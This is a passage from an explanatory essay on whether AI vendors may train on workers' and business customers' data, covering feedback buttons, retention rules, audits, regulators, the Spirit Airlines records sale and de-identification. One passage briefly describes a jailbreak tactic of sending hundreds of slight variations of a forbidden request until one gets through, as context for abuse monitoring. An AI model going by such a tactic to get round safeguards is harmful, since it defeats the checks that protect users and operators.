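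Mazo suggests reserving board seats for elected workers, or creating other bodies in which workers share in decisions. That would include workers whom unions don't represent. In the United States, though, an employer that sets up a staff committee and negotiates with it over working conditions may violate the legal ban on company-dominated unions.

Even if every clerk at one insurer refuses, the vendor can learn from clerks at other insurers, so the whole workforce's refusal has as little effect as the single clerk's did. The Writers Guild partly avoids this problem by bargaining with the major studios jointly. Clerks would need a similar arrangement across the insurance industry, which would be hard to justify over edited letters where even pay is negotiated company by company.

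### The employer's need to run the business

Employers complain that collective rights slow everything down. Luther, a law firm that advises companies, argues that some works councils obstruct new software on principle and exercise their rights just for the sake of it. That view is expected from a firm with such clients, but the complaint has some merit. AI software changes every few weeks. If each new feature that logs an edit needs a new agreement, the insurer's clerks may wait months for something that clerks elsewhere already have.

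A framework agreement can avoid much of the delay by setting conditions in advance. For example, it could let the vendor add features freely as long as they send no new kind of record outside the company. German industry seems to expect such agreements to become routine, since the digital trade association Bitkom has published a guide to drafting them, *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026).

The employer's point about confidentiality is still valid, because policyholders didn't elect the works council. But it doesn't prevent workers from deciding together if training requires the agreement of both the insurer and the council.

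### Workers who want a better tool

Some workers a union represents would like the vendor to learn from them. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, told Bansal about the pressure to do more work and to "use this thing that doesn't work to do that work". A clerk under the same pressure who corrects the same wrong policy exclusion every morning would probably be glad if the software learned to stop citing it. A blanket ban on training would be one more decision that goes against what that clerk wants.

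A sensible agreement would therefore treat different kinds of records differently. It could let clerks choose which corrections of factual errors to submit, and rule out collecting keystrokes and timings. Meta did not offer its staff this kind of agreement, so they could not agree to teach the model about dropdown menus while withholding their messages.

A majority vote can settle disagreements among workers, but their interests will still differ. An experienced clerk two years from retirement may happily trade the team's corrections for a bonus, while a trainee needs the skills behind those corrections to still be worth paying for in ten years. Contractors and temporary staff may produce just as many corrections but have no vote.

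European law gives the minority some protection. A German employer had an agreement with its works council that let it send certain staff data to its parent company's server to test Workday, a personnel system. It sent more than the agreement allowed, including salaries, home addresses and tax numbers, and one employee sued. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that agreements of this kind must comply with the GDPR and that judges may review them in full, so a works council can't sign away a clerk's data-protection rights any more than the insurer can. In May 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200.

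The €200 case also depended on a breach that the employee could discover and prove. This is much harder when the records go to an outside developer. A works council can read the insurer's contract with the vendor and ask to see the settings page, but the developer hasn't signed the works agreement, and the council has no right to inspect the developer's training data. The clerks' agreement with the insurer therefore protects them only to the extent that the insurer's suppliers keep their own promises.

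## Whether a promise not to train on business data holds

An insurer that chooses an AI supplier for its contract terms is relying mainly on the developer's promise not to train on business customers' data unless they agree. The developer could break that promise. It could also train on the data or keep it in ways the wording allows, which are easier to trace than a breach.

### The rating button

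Suppose the insurer also gives its clerks Claude for Work, Anthropic's assistant for organisations. By default, Anthropic won't train on what they type. But if a clerk clicks thumbs-down on a curt letter, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* A clerk who meant to complain about two sentences therefore also sends Anthropic whatever the conversation contained about the policyholder.

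As safeguards, Anthropic separates the conversation from the user's and customer's IDs before using it, and doesn't combine it with the clerk's other conversations. It leaves out raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, but includes text the clerk has copied into the chat. An account owner can also remove the button for everyone.

The employer's practical argument for control was that one willing clerk can break a promise of confidentiality. An annoyed clerk can also do so by rating a response, which sends the whole conversation to the developer, unless the owner has turned off a setting called "Rate chats". The button is also one of the few points at which the person who did the work decides what the developer gets. But it is an imperfect example of consent, because the clerk may only have meant to complain about one letter.

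How Anthropic may use feedback from Claude Code depends on how the user sends it. Claude Code sometimes prompts users to rate a session, and their response records only the rating. A second prompt may then request the transcript. Anthropic keeps transcripts shared this way for up to six months and says it will not train on them. If the user types "/feedback" instead, Anthropic receives the full conversation, including code, keeps it for five years and may use it to improve its products.

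OpenAI's contract is broader, since clause 9.3 lets OpenAI "use and exploit Feedback without restriction or compensation". ConductAtlas' *Feedback License Grant* still recorded the clause in July 2026. The contract defines feedback as "any feedback provided by Customer to OpenAI regarding the Services". This doesn't settle whether feedback means only a thumbs-down rating or also the letter being rated.

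The narrow reading seems better because a conversation is customer content, and clause 4.2 makes no exception for rated conversations. A letter about a burst pipe also isn't "regarding the Services".

But the narrow reading protects less than it seems to, because 4.2 allows training once the customer "explicitly agrees". In the Playground for programmers, a thumbs-down opens a form with a notice that OpenAI may use the current chat to train its models. OpenAI can then train on the conversation under the exception in 4.2, without relying on 9.3.

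In the Playground, at least, the customer has agreed, because an account owner must first switch feedback on. Without that step, a clerk's click would be a weak basis for training, since section 4.2 requires the customer's agreement and the contract distinguishes the customer from its end users. OpenAI could answer that the contract makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts.

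Clause 9.3 also survives the end of the contract, but clause 4.2 is not listed among the clauses that do. The omission has limited effect because OpenAI must still delete most customer content, and under another surviving clause it has no intellectual property rights in that content. However, OpenAI can still use a comment that the clerk typed into a feedback box.

Microsoft and Google collect much the same material but promise not to train their main models on it.

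| Product | What goes with a rating | Training | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Work | The whole conversation | Allowed | An owner can remove the button |
| OpenAI's API Playground | The conversation so far, with uploaded files, if the user shares it | Allowed | Off until an owner switches it on |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The prompt and response on pressing Submit; files, chat history and logs if the user agrees | Not for foundation models | IT administrators can turn feedback off |
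| Gemini in Google Workspace | The prompt, the output and source documents, if the boxes stay ticked | Not for the generative models behind Workspace's AI | The user, through the tick boxes |

Microsoft uses the feedback "only to improve Copilot" for all users, not just the person who sent it. Its 2025 wording, quoted in *Microsoft 365 Copilot, Azure OpenAI Service do not train* (2025), rules out training the "foundation LLMs", the large general models that Copilot runs on. It may still allow training smaller models, such as one that picks which documents Copilot should read. IT administrators can see the feedback with the employee's name on it, so employees may want to avoid rude comments about the software there.

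Google keeps feedback for up to 18 months and uses it to follow trends, fix bugs and improve safety features. Giving feedback is voluntary, but it includes the prompt and output unless the user unticks the boxes.

### Labels and usage figures

The promises cover content, but a developer can learn some things without it. When Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic, it logs response times, errors and usage patterns by default, though the usage log contains no code or file paths. This logging is normally off when a customer reaches Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Some customers arrange zero data retention, under which the developer stores no prompts or replies after answering. Even then, Anthropic may keep usage statistics from Claude Code, according to its *API and data retention*.

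ConductAtlas' *OpenAI enterprise privacy* recorded in July 2026 that OpenAI runs business customers' data through automated classifiers, partly "to better understand how its services are used". A classifier might label the clerk's request as insurance correspondence. That label is neither an input nor an output, so 4.2 doesn't clearly protect it. Similarly, Atlassian's metadata rule applies more broadly than its rule for written content.

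Producing the label is different because OpenAI has to read the content to do it. Learning how people use a product doesn't clearly fit any of the purposes 4.2 allows, and it is close to the improvement 4.2 forbids. OpenAI could argue that it can't run a service without knowing what people do with it.

A model can't learn how to refuse a claim politely from a label such as "insurance correspondence". But if a developer saw from a million such labels that insurers were sending far more letters than before, it could hire people to write model claims letters and train on those. The insurers' clerks would then have influenced the training, even though none of their sentences were used. It is hard to say that this breaks a promise about training data, and most customers would probably not mind, though clerks worried about their jobs might.

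### Keeping data without training on it

Developers also keep business data to look for abuse. A customer may have good reason to object, but a stored copy isn't evidence that the developer trained on the data.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its strongest models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. These "covered models" are Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, from version 5 onwards. Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, someone may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, and each can look harmless alone.

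The retention rule changed nothing for most business customers, because Anthropic already kept their data for a time. It affected those that had arranged zero retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode their earlier agreements, and added that Anthropic doesn't use the data for training. An insurer with a zero-retention agreement could turn on retention for one workspace and leave the others unchanged, or do without the new models.

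By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires otherwise. It may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention.

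OpenAI's contract has a similar exception and defines abuse broadly. "Abusive Customer Content" includes anything that violates the contract's restrictions, which cover attacks as well as infringing someone's rights and using outputs to build a competing model. OpenAI may keep such content after the contract ends. It is unclear whether OpenAI may also train an abuse filter on it, because section 4.2 allows the use of content to prevent abuse but forbids its use to improve the service, and a better filter does both.

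Zero retention matters to the promise not to train on business data because a developer can't later train on data it no longer has. If the developer keeps the data, the customer has to trust it not to train on it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, from September 2026, treats "we won't train on your data" and "we don't have your data" as different promises. It adds that attackers can steal stored data and courts can demand it. In The New York Times' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this didn't affect customers with zero retention because it had none of their data to preserve.

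Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under the new rule, and in September Anthropic offered an alternative. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can store the data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated monitoring still searches the data for misuse, but the warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention.

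Anthropic designed this system with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. The banks' objections changed the arrangement within about three months, which suggests that banks can bargain effectively, though other employers may not be able to. OpenAI has promised a comparable system. Neither company had published an independent audit of its design by September, and it was unclear how their software would read data that their staff could not.

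Customers who buy a model through another company's cloud also need to check whether the cloud provider keeps their data and shares it with the model's developer. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that lets Amazon do both, and some models require it. Anthropic states that data retained under its 30-day rule stays within Amazon's systems. The two descriptions may cover different models, so an insurer that promised its policyholders zero retention should ask which one applies to the model it uses.

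### Work on personal accounts

A clerk who uses a personal account at work comes under consumer terms, and the privacy settings may not do what the clerk expects. If someone who has opted out of training on ChatGPT clicks thumbs-up, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The ChatGPT setting also doesn't change the separate controls for training on full coding environments in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Anthropic keeps a consumer's Claude Code data for five years if the person allows training and for 30 days if they don't.

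An employer's contract doesn't always cover employees who sign in with a work account. OpenAI excludes OpenAI Academy, its free learning site, from its business terms, even for people who sign in with a workspace account. An employee who takes a course there on the employer's advice may therefore be outside the employer's contract while taking it.

An employer can't easily measure how much work happens on personal accounts, because that work doesn't appear in the logs its administrators can search. Some employers have even let staff work this way, as the Hamburg manufacturer did with ChatGPT.

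A strict policy can also make the problem worse. Suppose an insurer bars its clerks from using Fable 5 because their conversations would be stored for 30 days, though not used for training. A clerk with a deadline can still use it through a personal Claude account, where Anthropic also retains conversations and may train on them if the clerk's setting allows it.

### Terms that change during a contract

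The June rule shows how much a supplier can change after a customer has signed. Anthropic left its promise not to train on business data unchanged, but customers who had bought the stronger promise of zero retention lost it for the best models.

In May 2026, Microsoft cut the notice it gives before bringing in a new AI subprocessor (another company that handles customers' data on its behalf) from six months to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). In six months, an employer could examine the new company's terms and consult a works council, but 30 days is hardly enough to examine the terms.

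Even OpenAI customers with a signed order form come under the updated terms for features launched later, as soon as they first use them. A clerk may trigger this change by trying a new feature. OpenAI's service terms, last updated on 13 November 2026, also override the main agreement wherever the two conflict. In them, OpenAI withdraws any assurance that content in test versions of its products "will be secure".

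None of these changes removed the promise not to train, but ConductAtlas counted 24 changes to OpenAI's documents in one 30-day period. A small broker almost certainly won't pay someone to read them all, though a large insurer can.

### What audits cover

A customer can't watch a training run, but it could put an invented policy exclusion into its requests and ask a later model about it. If the model repeated the exclusion, that would be strong evidence that the requests were used for training. Failure to repeat it would show little, because models don't repeat most of what they were trained on.

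Developers therefore point to outside auditors. OpenAI has completed a SOC 2 audit, in which an accounting firm tests a company's controls. OpenAI says the audit confirmed that its controls meet industry standards "for security and confidentiality", but doesn't mention training. An auditor could establish that only authorised staff can open the insurer's letters without checking whether those staff had copied them into a training set.

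Google comes closest to claiming that outsiders check the promise itself. It restates its commitment not to train on customers' data without permission, then says that "independent auditors validate our practices" and lists certifications, including ISO 27001 for security, 27701 and 27018 for privacy, and 42001 for AI management. Google doesn't specify which of these audits, if any, tests the training promise. Microsoft relies on the same two privacy standards.

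The privacy standards are more promising than the security ones because they cover what a company does with personal data as well as who can access it. An auditor who applied them thoroughly ought to ask about training. But that question might not cover a claims letter with the names removed, and the customer can't tell from a certificate alone whether the auditor asked it.

The insurer's best existing way to check the promise is probably the yearly inspection that OpenAI's data-processing addendum allows. The ordinary audit report is less useful to the clerks because it is OpenAI's confidential information. The insurer may show it only to employees who need to know and who agree to keep it secret. That might include a few works council members, but not the forty people whose letters are at stake.

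There are decent reasons to think that developers keep their promise not to train on business data. Business customers pay them a great deal and would leave if they caught a developer breaking it. Many employees would also know about a training set made from customers' files, and any of them could reveal it. Anthropic states that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". A company's statement about itself is weak evidence, but in the United States a false statement of this kind can lead to action by a regulator.

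### What regulators have done

In January 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that companies selling access to AI models may be breaking the law if they promise not to train on customers' data and then do so, "be it directly or through workarounds". This applies whether the promise appears in a contract or an advertisement, and leaving out an important fact can also count as deception. The staff said that business users are covered too, and that taking a customer's competitively valuable information could also be unfair competition.

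The following month, the FTC warned against quietly and retroactively changing terms to allow AI training, The Record reported. The strongest penalty the staff mentioned was an order to delete models, which the FTC had already imposed on companies that built them with unlawfully obtained consumer data.

A staff blog post isn't a ruling, and the nearest recent case ended more mildly. In March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The agency alleged that in 2014 OkCupid gave an outside company nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location data, despite the app's privacy promises. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) identifies the recipient as a facial recognition company.

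According to ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*, the FTC's complaint alleged that no formal agreement restricted what the recipient could do with the photos, and that OkCupid had tried to hide the transfer. OkCupid and Match paid no fine, but a 20-year order bars them from misrepresenting their data practices and requires them to keep records and report to the FTC. The case came more than eleven years after the transfer.

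The FTC has also become more lenient with AI companies. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation (Mondaq, *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*). But it is still willing to protect businesses from false claims about AI. DLA Piper (2026) counted eight recent cases about exaggerated claims for AI products, seven of which involved marketing to other businesses. In one, a media company allegedly told small firms that its AI tool could pick up conversations through smart devices and use them to target advertising. A developer that lied to an insurer about training on the insurer's data would fit this pattern fairly well.

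None of these cases concerned an AI developer that trained on a business customer's data after promising not to. If no such breach ever came to light, that would be only mildly reassuring, because customers can't inspect a training run. OpenAI's standard contract also sends most disputes to private arbitration and bars group claims, so a customer who discovered a breach might settle it without anyone else hearing about it.

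### Records that would settle it

To check the promise properly, an auditor would need the developer to list every dataset used in each training run, where the data came from and which customer's permission covered it. The auditor could then pick examples from the training data and trace each one back to a permission.

That test would miss mislabelled data, so the auditor should also take records from customers who had refused and search the training data for them. The insurer could plant a few invented claims in its traffic and give the auditor a list of them.

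An audit that searches training data only for exact copies would miss synthetic examples made from business data. NVIDIA turned its employees' failed questions into thousands of synthetic examples, and a developer could do the same with claims letters. The records would have to show what each synthetic example was made from. The contract would also need to define training broadly enough to cover fine-tuning, reward models and abuse filters. Otherwise, the auditor might report no breach even if the developer had used the data for one of these purposes.

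Auditors could check what a developer trains on without making it public, just as security auditors already examine confidential systems and report only their findings. This would meet the objection developers will raise that their training data is a trade secret, which is a good reason not to publish the list. Anthropic already records each time a reviewer opens a customer's conversation, in a log that reviewers can't alter. It could record every transfer of customer data into a training set in the same way.

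Such an audit would be good enough for the insurer under the usual confidentiality terms, but it would help the clerks only if the insurer had permission to show them the result.

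## Whether removing names settles the workers' claim

Companies that want to learn from work records usually offer to remove the names first. Atlassian does this before it learns from its customers' metadata, and many vendors regard the remaining records as free to use because they no longer identify anyone. Many unions and privacy groups disagree. They have two separate complaints, and removing names can address only one.

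Suppose the claims-software vendor replaces the clerk's name with "user 17" and trains a model on the burst-pipe letter. The clerk may fear that someone will identify user 17 and learn how slowly they work and what they typed about the team leader. The clerk may also fear that the software will learn to refuse claims politely, so that the insurer needs fewer clerks. Removing the identifying details well resolves the first fear but not the second, because a model can learn just as much from the two rewritten sentences without a name attached.

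The fullest test of this question so far is the sale of Spirit Airlines' internal records to Google. The workers had a union, lawyers and a judge, which is more than most people whose records train a model will have.

### What Google bought

Spirit, an American low-cost airline, stopped flying on 2 May 2026, and about 17,000 people lost their jobs. In August its records went to auction in bankruptcy court. Google opened the bidding at $5 million and won with $10 million, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*. Mercor, which supplies AI training data, became the backup buyer at $7.5 million. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reported that Google planned to use the records to improve its products and AI models.

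The August agreement listed the records in detail, and it treated staff and customers very differently.

| Record | Approximate number | Part of the August sale |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 100 million | Yes |
| Microsoft Teams messages | 500 million | Yes |
| IT support tickets | 668,000 | Yes |
| Employee records, going back to 1986 | 176,000 | Yes |
| Payroll records | 3.4 million | Yes |
| Time cards | 1.1 million | Yes |
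| Customer profiles | 97.5 million | No |
| Recordings of customers' calls | 30.9 million | No |
| Customer chat sessions | 15.8 million | No |

On these figures, Google paid less than 1.7 cents for each email or message, because the price also covered 30 million lines of code and the history of 763,391 flights. A court filing in November listed about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). Those totals would lower the price to 0.4 cents each.

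An airline's old emails are valuable because they connect to its other records. If a check-in screen freezes, an employee opens a ticket, colleagues argue about the cause by email, a programmer changes the code, and the next day's records show whether the queue moved. A company training an AI agent to do office work wants the whole sequence, which it can't get from public web pages.

The agreement protected these connections. It required a contractor to remove personal details to the standard in California's privacy law "while preserving referential integrity across the data set". Each person therefore keeps the same code throughout the data after their name is removed, so employee 4312's emails still lead to employee 4312's tickets and time cards. A code attached to years of shifts and messages can identify someone almost as well as a name. For example, only one person may have worked out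 of a small airport on certain dates and complained about a broken oven.

Google could also choose the contractor, comment on its work and pay for it. The Next Web calls this standard commercial drafting, which seems right, but the terms left Google, the buyer, in charge of a process meant to protect people from it. Mercor had offered $5.2 million for cleaned data, then $7 million if it could take the raw data and clean it itself. Some of the increase may reflect rising bids, but Mercor evidently saw an advantage in deciding what to remove.

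### The flight attendants' objection

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, the union for Spirit's cabin crew, objected in the bankruptcy court in August. *‘Adding insult to injury’* (Hong, 2026) reports its argument that the sale's privacy terms were "consumer-facing" while the records were mostly about employees. The union also pointed out that a record can be confidential without naming anyone, and that the preserved links might let someone follow one person through the data. Gizmodo quotes its complaint that the California standard "was built for customers".

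The last point is weaker than it sounds, because California's law has counted employees as consumers since 2023. The agreement also excluded anything defined as personal data under data-protection laws. Google relied on that exclusion when it told Hong that it would "not receive any personal information from this dataset".

But no independent party had checked whether this was true of the staff. The court-appointed consumer privacy ombudsman recommended approval after considering the risks to Spirit's 97 million customers. Her review did not assess the risks to employees, according to EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026).

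The union made a broader claim in public than in court. In a statement published by CWA (2026), its president, Sara Nelson, said "Our data simply is not for sale" and "We did not and do not consent". In court, the union said it did not want to stop the estate from "monetizing data assets" and defined the flight attendants' interest as confidentiality. Making the records perfectly anonymous would therefore resolve the legal objection but not Nelson's.

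The union may have chosen the narrower argument because American law offered it few others. Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection* reports experts' view that even this objection raised novel legal questions. Spirit also owed its flight attendants for vacation and sick leave, so they presumably had some interest in the estate raising money.

The privacy group EPIC and the law professor Seema Patel filed their brief on 1 October. EPIC's lawyers Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji argue that staff messages may reveal an illness, a religion or an attempt to organise against management, and that a buyer could combine the messages with public information to work out who wrote them. They add that nobody who accepted a job at Spirit could have expected the records of that job to train an AI model.

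EPIC also warned the court that if employers can sell staff data when their business fails, they have a reason to collect as much as possible and "store it indefinitely", in the words of the brief quoted in EPIC's *Companies are selling worker data to train AI*. This is a good argument against the sale as a whole, because de-identification doesn't remove the incentive and, if anything, makes the data easier to sell.

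Members of Congress made similar points in a letter to Google and Spirit on 8 October, published by Rep. Hoyle's office (2026). They wanted payroll data, time cards and training records left out, along with crews' voluntary safety reports, since crews may stop filing these if they expect them to leave the airline. They also asked for a ban on profiling groups of workers, which a company can do without identifying anyone, for instance by studying how the crews at one base respond to late shift changes.

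### What the union won

Google agreed to new terms, and the union withdrew its objection on 9 November. The new terms excluded safety and disciplinary records and identification documents, as well as the medical and drug-testing records that Spirit had already agreed to exclude, according to Smalley (2026) in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*.

An independent assessor, chosen with the union, must also review the de-identified data. Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* explains that the contractor estimates the risk that someone could identify employees or passengers, and can't certify the data until the assessor has examined that estimate. Google must keep the data confidential and may not knowingly try to identify anyone in it. The terms also bar it from profiling employees, according to EconoTimes.

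Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* reported that other unions also dropped their objections. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. The same day, the flight attendants' union filed a formal notice that it would withdraw its objection on the condition that a written order substantially matched the agreed terms. The next day, EconoTimes reported that the order and the transfer were still outstanding.

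The union called the result "an historic win for worker privacy protections", according to Aero Crew News' *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026). That is fair as far as the first complaint goes. Three months earlier, Google alone could choose who removed the names, and nobody had assessed the risk to staff. Former employees can't enforce a contract they didn't sign, but writing the terms into a court order may also help with that, since the union could presumably ask the judge to enforce the order.

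Some risk remains because the new process still aims to preserve the links between records. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company and so stands to benefit from such warnings, told Smalley that each time somebody copies, licenses or breaches a dataset like this, someone finds a way to connect the details.

The union won almost nothing on the second complaint. Google may still train AI on the remaining emails and messages, and none of the reported terms gives the people who wrote them a share of the price. Split among the 17,000 people who lost their jobs, $10 million would have been about $590 each. Smalley reports that experts expect the messages to be useful for training agents to do professional work. Workers who fear being replaced would object to that use, but the union's lawyers had not asked the court to prevent it.

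### Old records and live feedback

Spirit sold work records, not feedback from an AI deployment, and most of the records were not about an AI system. Unlike a clerk's correction, which shows what a model got wrong, an old email between two schedulers shows only how people did a task.

The workers' position is still similar. In both cases, people produced the records by doing their jobs, somebody else can pass them on, and the offer to remove names is supposed to end the discussion. The links also matter in both cases, because a vendor that wants to see how a clerk's corrections change over a year has to keep some code for that clerk.

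The clerk has less opportunity to object than Spirit's staff had. A bankruptcy sale happens once, with public filings, a deadline for objections and a judge who must approve it. Feedback can leave the insurer every day because an administrator spent a minute changing a setting. Spirit's former employees could also object without upsetting a manager, since they no longer had one there.

De-identification can even take away a power workers had. Meta said it couldn't delete any one person's recordings because they had been de-identified. Once the vendor threw away the list of names, the clerk could no longer withdraw user 17's letters or show that they were worth paying for.

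### The market for company files

Spirit's sale was unusually large, but companies were already selling such files. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), SimpleClosure, which helps failed startups shut down, began selling their data in April 2026 and has since handled more than 150 deals. SimpleClosure expects to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year. One founder, Keelan Miskell, received about $25,000 for his company's code and expected perhaps $15,000 more for its files and messages in Google, Notion, Figma and Slack.

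Companies that are still operating can sell their data too. *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes brokers offering businesses one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for emails, documents, Slack messages and tickets. Some brokers claim that AI labs are spending more than $45 billion on private data, though a sales pitch is a poor source for that figure. The offers themselves are real, and they far exceed the roughly $17,000 a year that an insurer could save by sharing its traffic with OpenAI, so an employer that turned down free tokens might consider them more seriously.

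Buyers want the files partly to build practice environments for AI agents. Surge AI, another training-data company, uses them for what it calls reinforcement-learning gyms, where agents attempt realistic office tasks and receive a score. According to Nick Heiner, who leads that work, a company whose Slack conversations are varied and deep enough may have more to sell in those alone than a different company has in its messages, emails and calendars together. The price therefore depends on how well employees explained things to each other, but their employer receives the money.

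Nearly all the data companies claim that no identifying information reaches the models. EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails* reproduces a WIRED passage in which Tobin-Miyaji of EPIC doubts that anonymising can remove every privacy problem. But a buyer that wants workers' skills has little use for their names, so it loses little by giving them up. That makes the promise to anonymise easier to believe and explains why buyers are so willing to offer it.

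### When a record is anonymous in Europe

European law distinguishes anonymous data, which the GDPR doesn't cover, from pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name and someone keeps the key. On 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified this distinction in *EDPS v SRB*.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on its decisions. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and kept the key. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The EU's data-protection supervisor, the EDPS, agreed, and the dispute went to court.

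The court reached three conclusions that bear on feedback at work:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, so a regulator needs no further analysis to show that link.
- Coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. It may be anonymous for a recipient that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person, whether by using the key or by comparing the data with other information.
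- The duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when the organisation collects it, and depends on what that organisation can identify. The SRB should therefore have mentioned Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

The case arose under the data-protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR. Under the ruling, whether the clerk's corrections are personal data depends on who holds them. The insurer knows who user 17 is, so the corrections remain personal data for the insurer, and it has to tell the clerk who will receive them. The vendor runs the user accounts and can probably look up the name too. A developer that receives only coded sentences may have no realistic way to identify the clerk. In that case the GDPR wouldn't apply to the developer's training, and the clerk would have no right to object to it.

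That is a sensible answer to the first complaint. If nobody who holds the data can connect it to the clerk, little privacy is left to protect. The second complaint then falls outside the law, because the GDPR protects people from the misuse of information about them and has no rule about skill. A worker who wants to prevent the training has to act earlier, while the insurer or the vendor still holds the data in identifiable form and needs a legal basis for passing it on.

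### Recognising people by what they write

Whether someone can realistically identify a person depends on the cost, the time and the available technology, and language models have made identification cheaper, faster and technically easier. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) measured how often a system based on language models could match two profiles belonging to the same person. They needed cases in which they already knew the answer, so they took users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links. In other tests they split one person's Reddit posts into two profiles.

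At its best, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were right. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. The researchers also tried the system on interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI in their work. Anthropic had removed identifying details before publishing the interviews, but the system still identified about 7% of the scientists.

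The first figure probably overstates the danger to a claims clerk. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page make little effort to stay anonymous, and they write about themselves, whereas a clerk's letter about a wet carpet contains little about the clerk. The interviews are a closer comparison, but the scientists in them describe unusual projects that they have often published under their own names.

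Spirit's messages fall in between. Colleagues talk about their children, their illnesses and each other, and the preserved links group years of such remarks under one code. If 7% of the 17,000 who lost their jobs were recognisable, that would be about 1,200 people. Nobody knows whether the real rate would be close to 7%, and the independent reviewer has to find out before the data is transferred. An incorrect match can also do harm, since a future employer might reject an applicant over something a stranger wrote.

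Even if a company removed names carefully in 2024, a newer model may be able to trace the records to individual workers. The company can't redo the removal on copies it has already sold.

### Washington's bill

*Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Washington State's proposed Worker Data Privacy Act would prohibit employers from selling even de-identified work records. Its sponsor, state representative Mary Fosse, complains that employers can now treat their workers' messages like "scrap metal". The state's labour council supports a law because most workers have no union to negotiate what Spirit's flight attendants got. Wilkins says the bill is also meant to keep employers from using such records to train their own models.

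The bill was still a proposal in early December 2026, and the legislature next meets in January 2027. Washington's record on privacy gives some reason to doubt that it will pass. More than 20 states have passed laws modelled on a bill first introduced in Washington in 2019, but Washington still had no such law in August, as Kaste reported in *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation* (2026). Virginia's law, one of those laws, excludes people acting as employees, whom the new bill would cover.

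The bill would address the second complaint, at least for sales, because it covers de-identified records. Its effect on feedback would depend on its wording. A ban on selling might cover an employer that shares data in return for free tokens, but an insurer that lets its vendor learn from corrections without charge may not be selling data. A ban on every transfer would cover the insurer too, but also most ordinary office software, unless lawmakers made an exception for data that a supplier needs to run the service.

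Opponents could fairly object that a flat ban also overrules workers who want to sell. Spirit's former staff might have preferred a share of $10 million to a rule under which the estate got nothing. A law could instead require the workers' agreement, which would let them choose.

### What would settle each complaint

The complaint about being recognised is mostly factual, and a test could settle it. Before any records leave the employer, an outside team would try to name the people in a sample of the processed data, using the best available models and any public information. The employer and the workers would agree beforehand on how many correct identifications were too many. The recipient would have to repeat the test as models improve and pay anyone who was identified. Spirit's reviewer only has to examine the contractor's own estimate of the risk, which is a weaker check than actually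 trying to identify people.

The workers' complaint that their records help train a substitute for them also depends partly on facts that could be tested. Newsroom America notes that no company has released tests comparing training on real work records with the alternatives. A developer could train two versions of an agent, one with a workforce's records and one without, and publish how well each does that workforce's job. If both did equally well, the workers would have lost little from the use of their records, though the agent might replace them anyway.

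If the version with the records did much better, the two sides would still disagree about what the workers are owed, and no test can decide that. Employers would say that wages already paid for the skill. Workers could ask for a right to refuse, a share of the price, or a promise about jobs. Le Monde's journalists get a quarter of the proceeds from AI licensing. The same share would have given each of the 17,000 people who lost their jobs at Spirit about $147. Few of them would consider that fair payment for helping to automate their next job, so an agreement about how the employer may use the resulting agent would probably be worth more to them.

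## How much feedback from use changes a model

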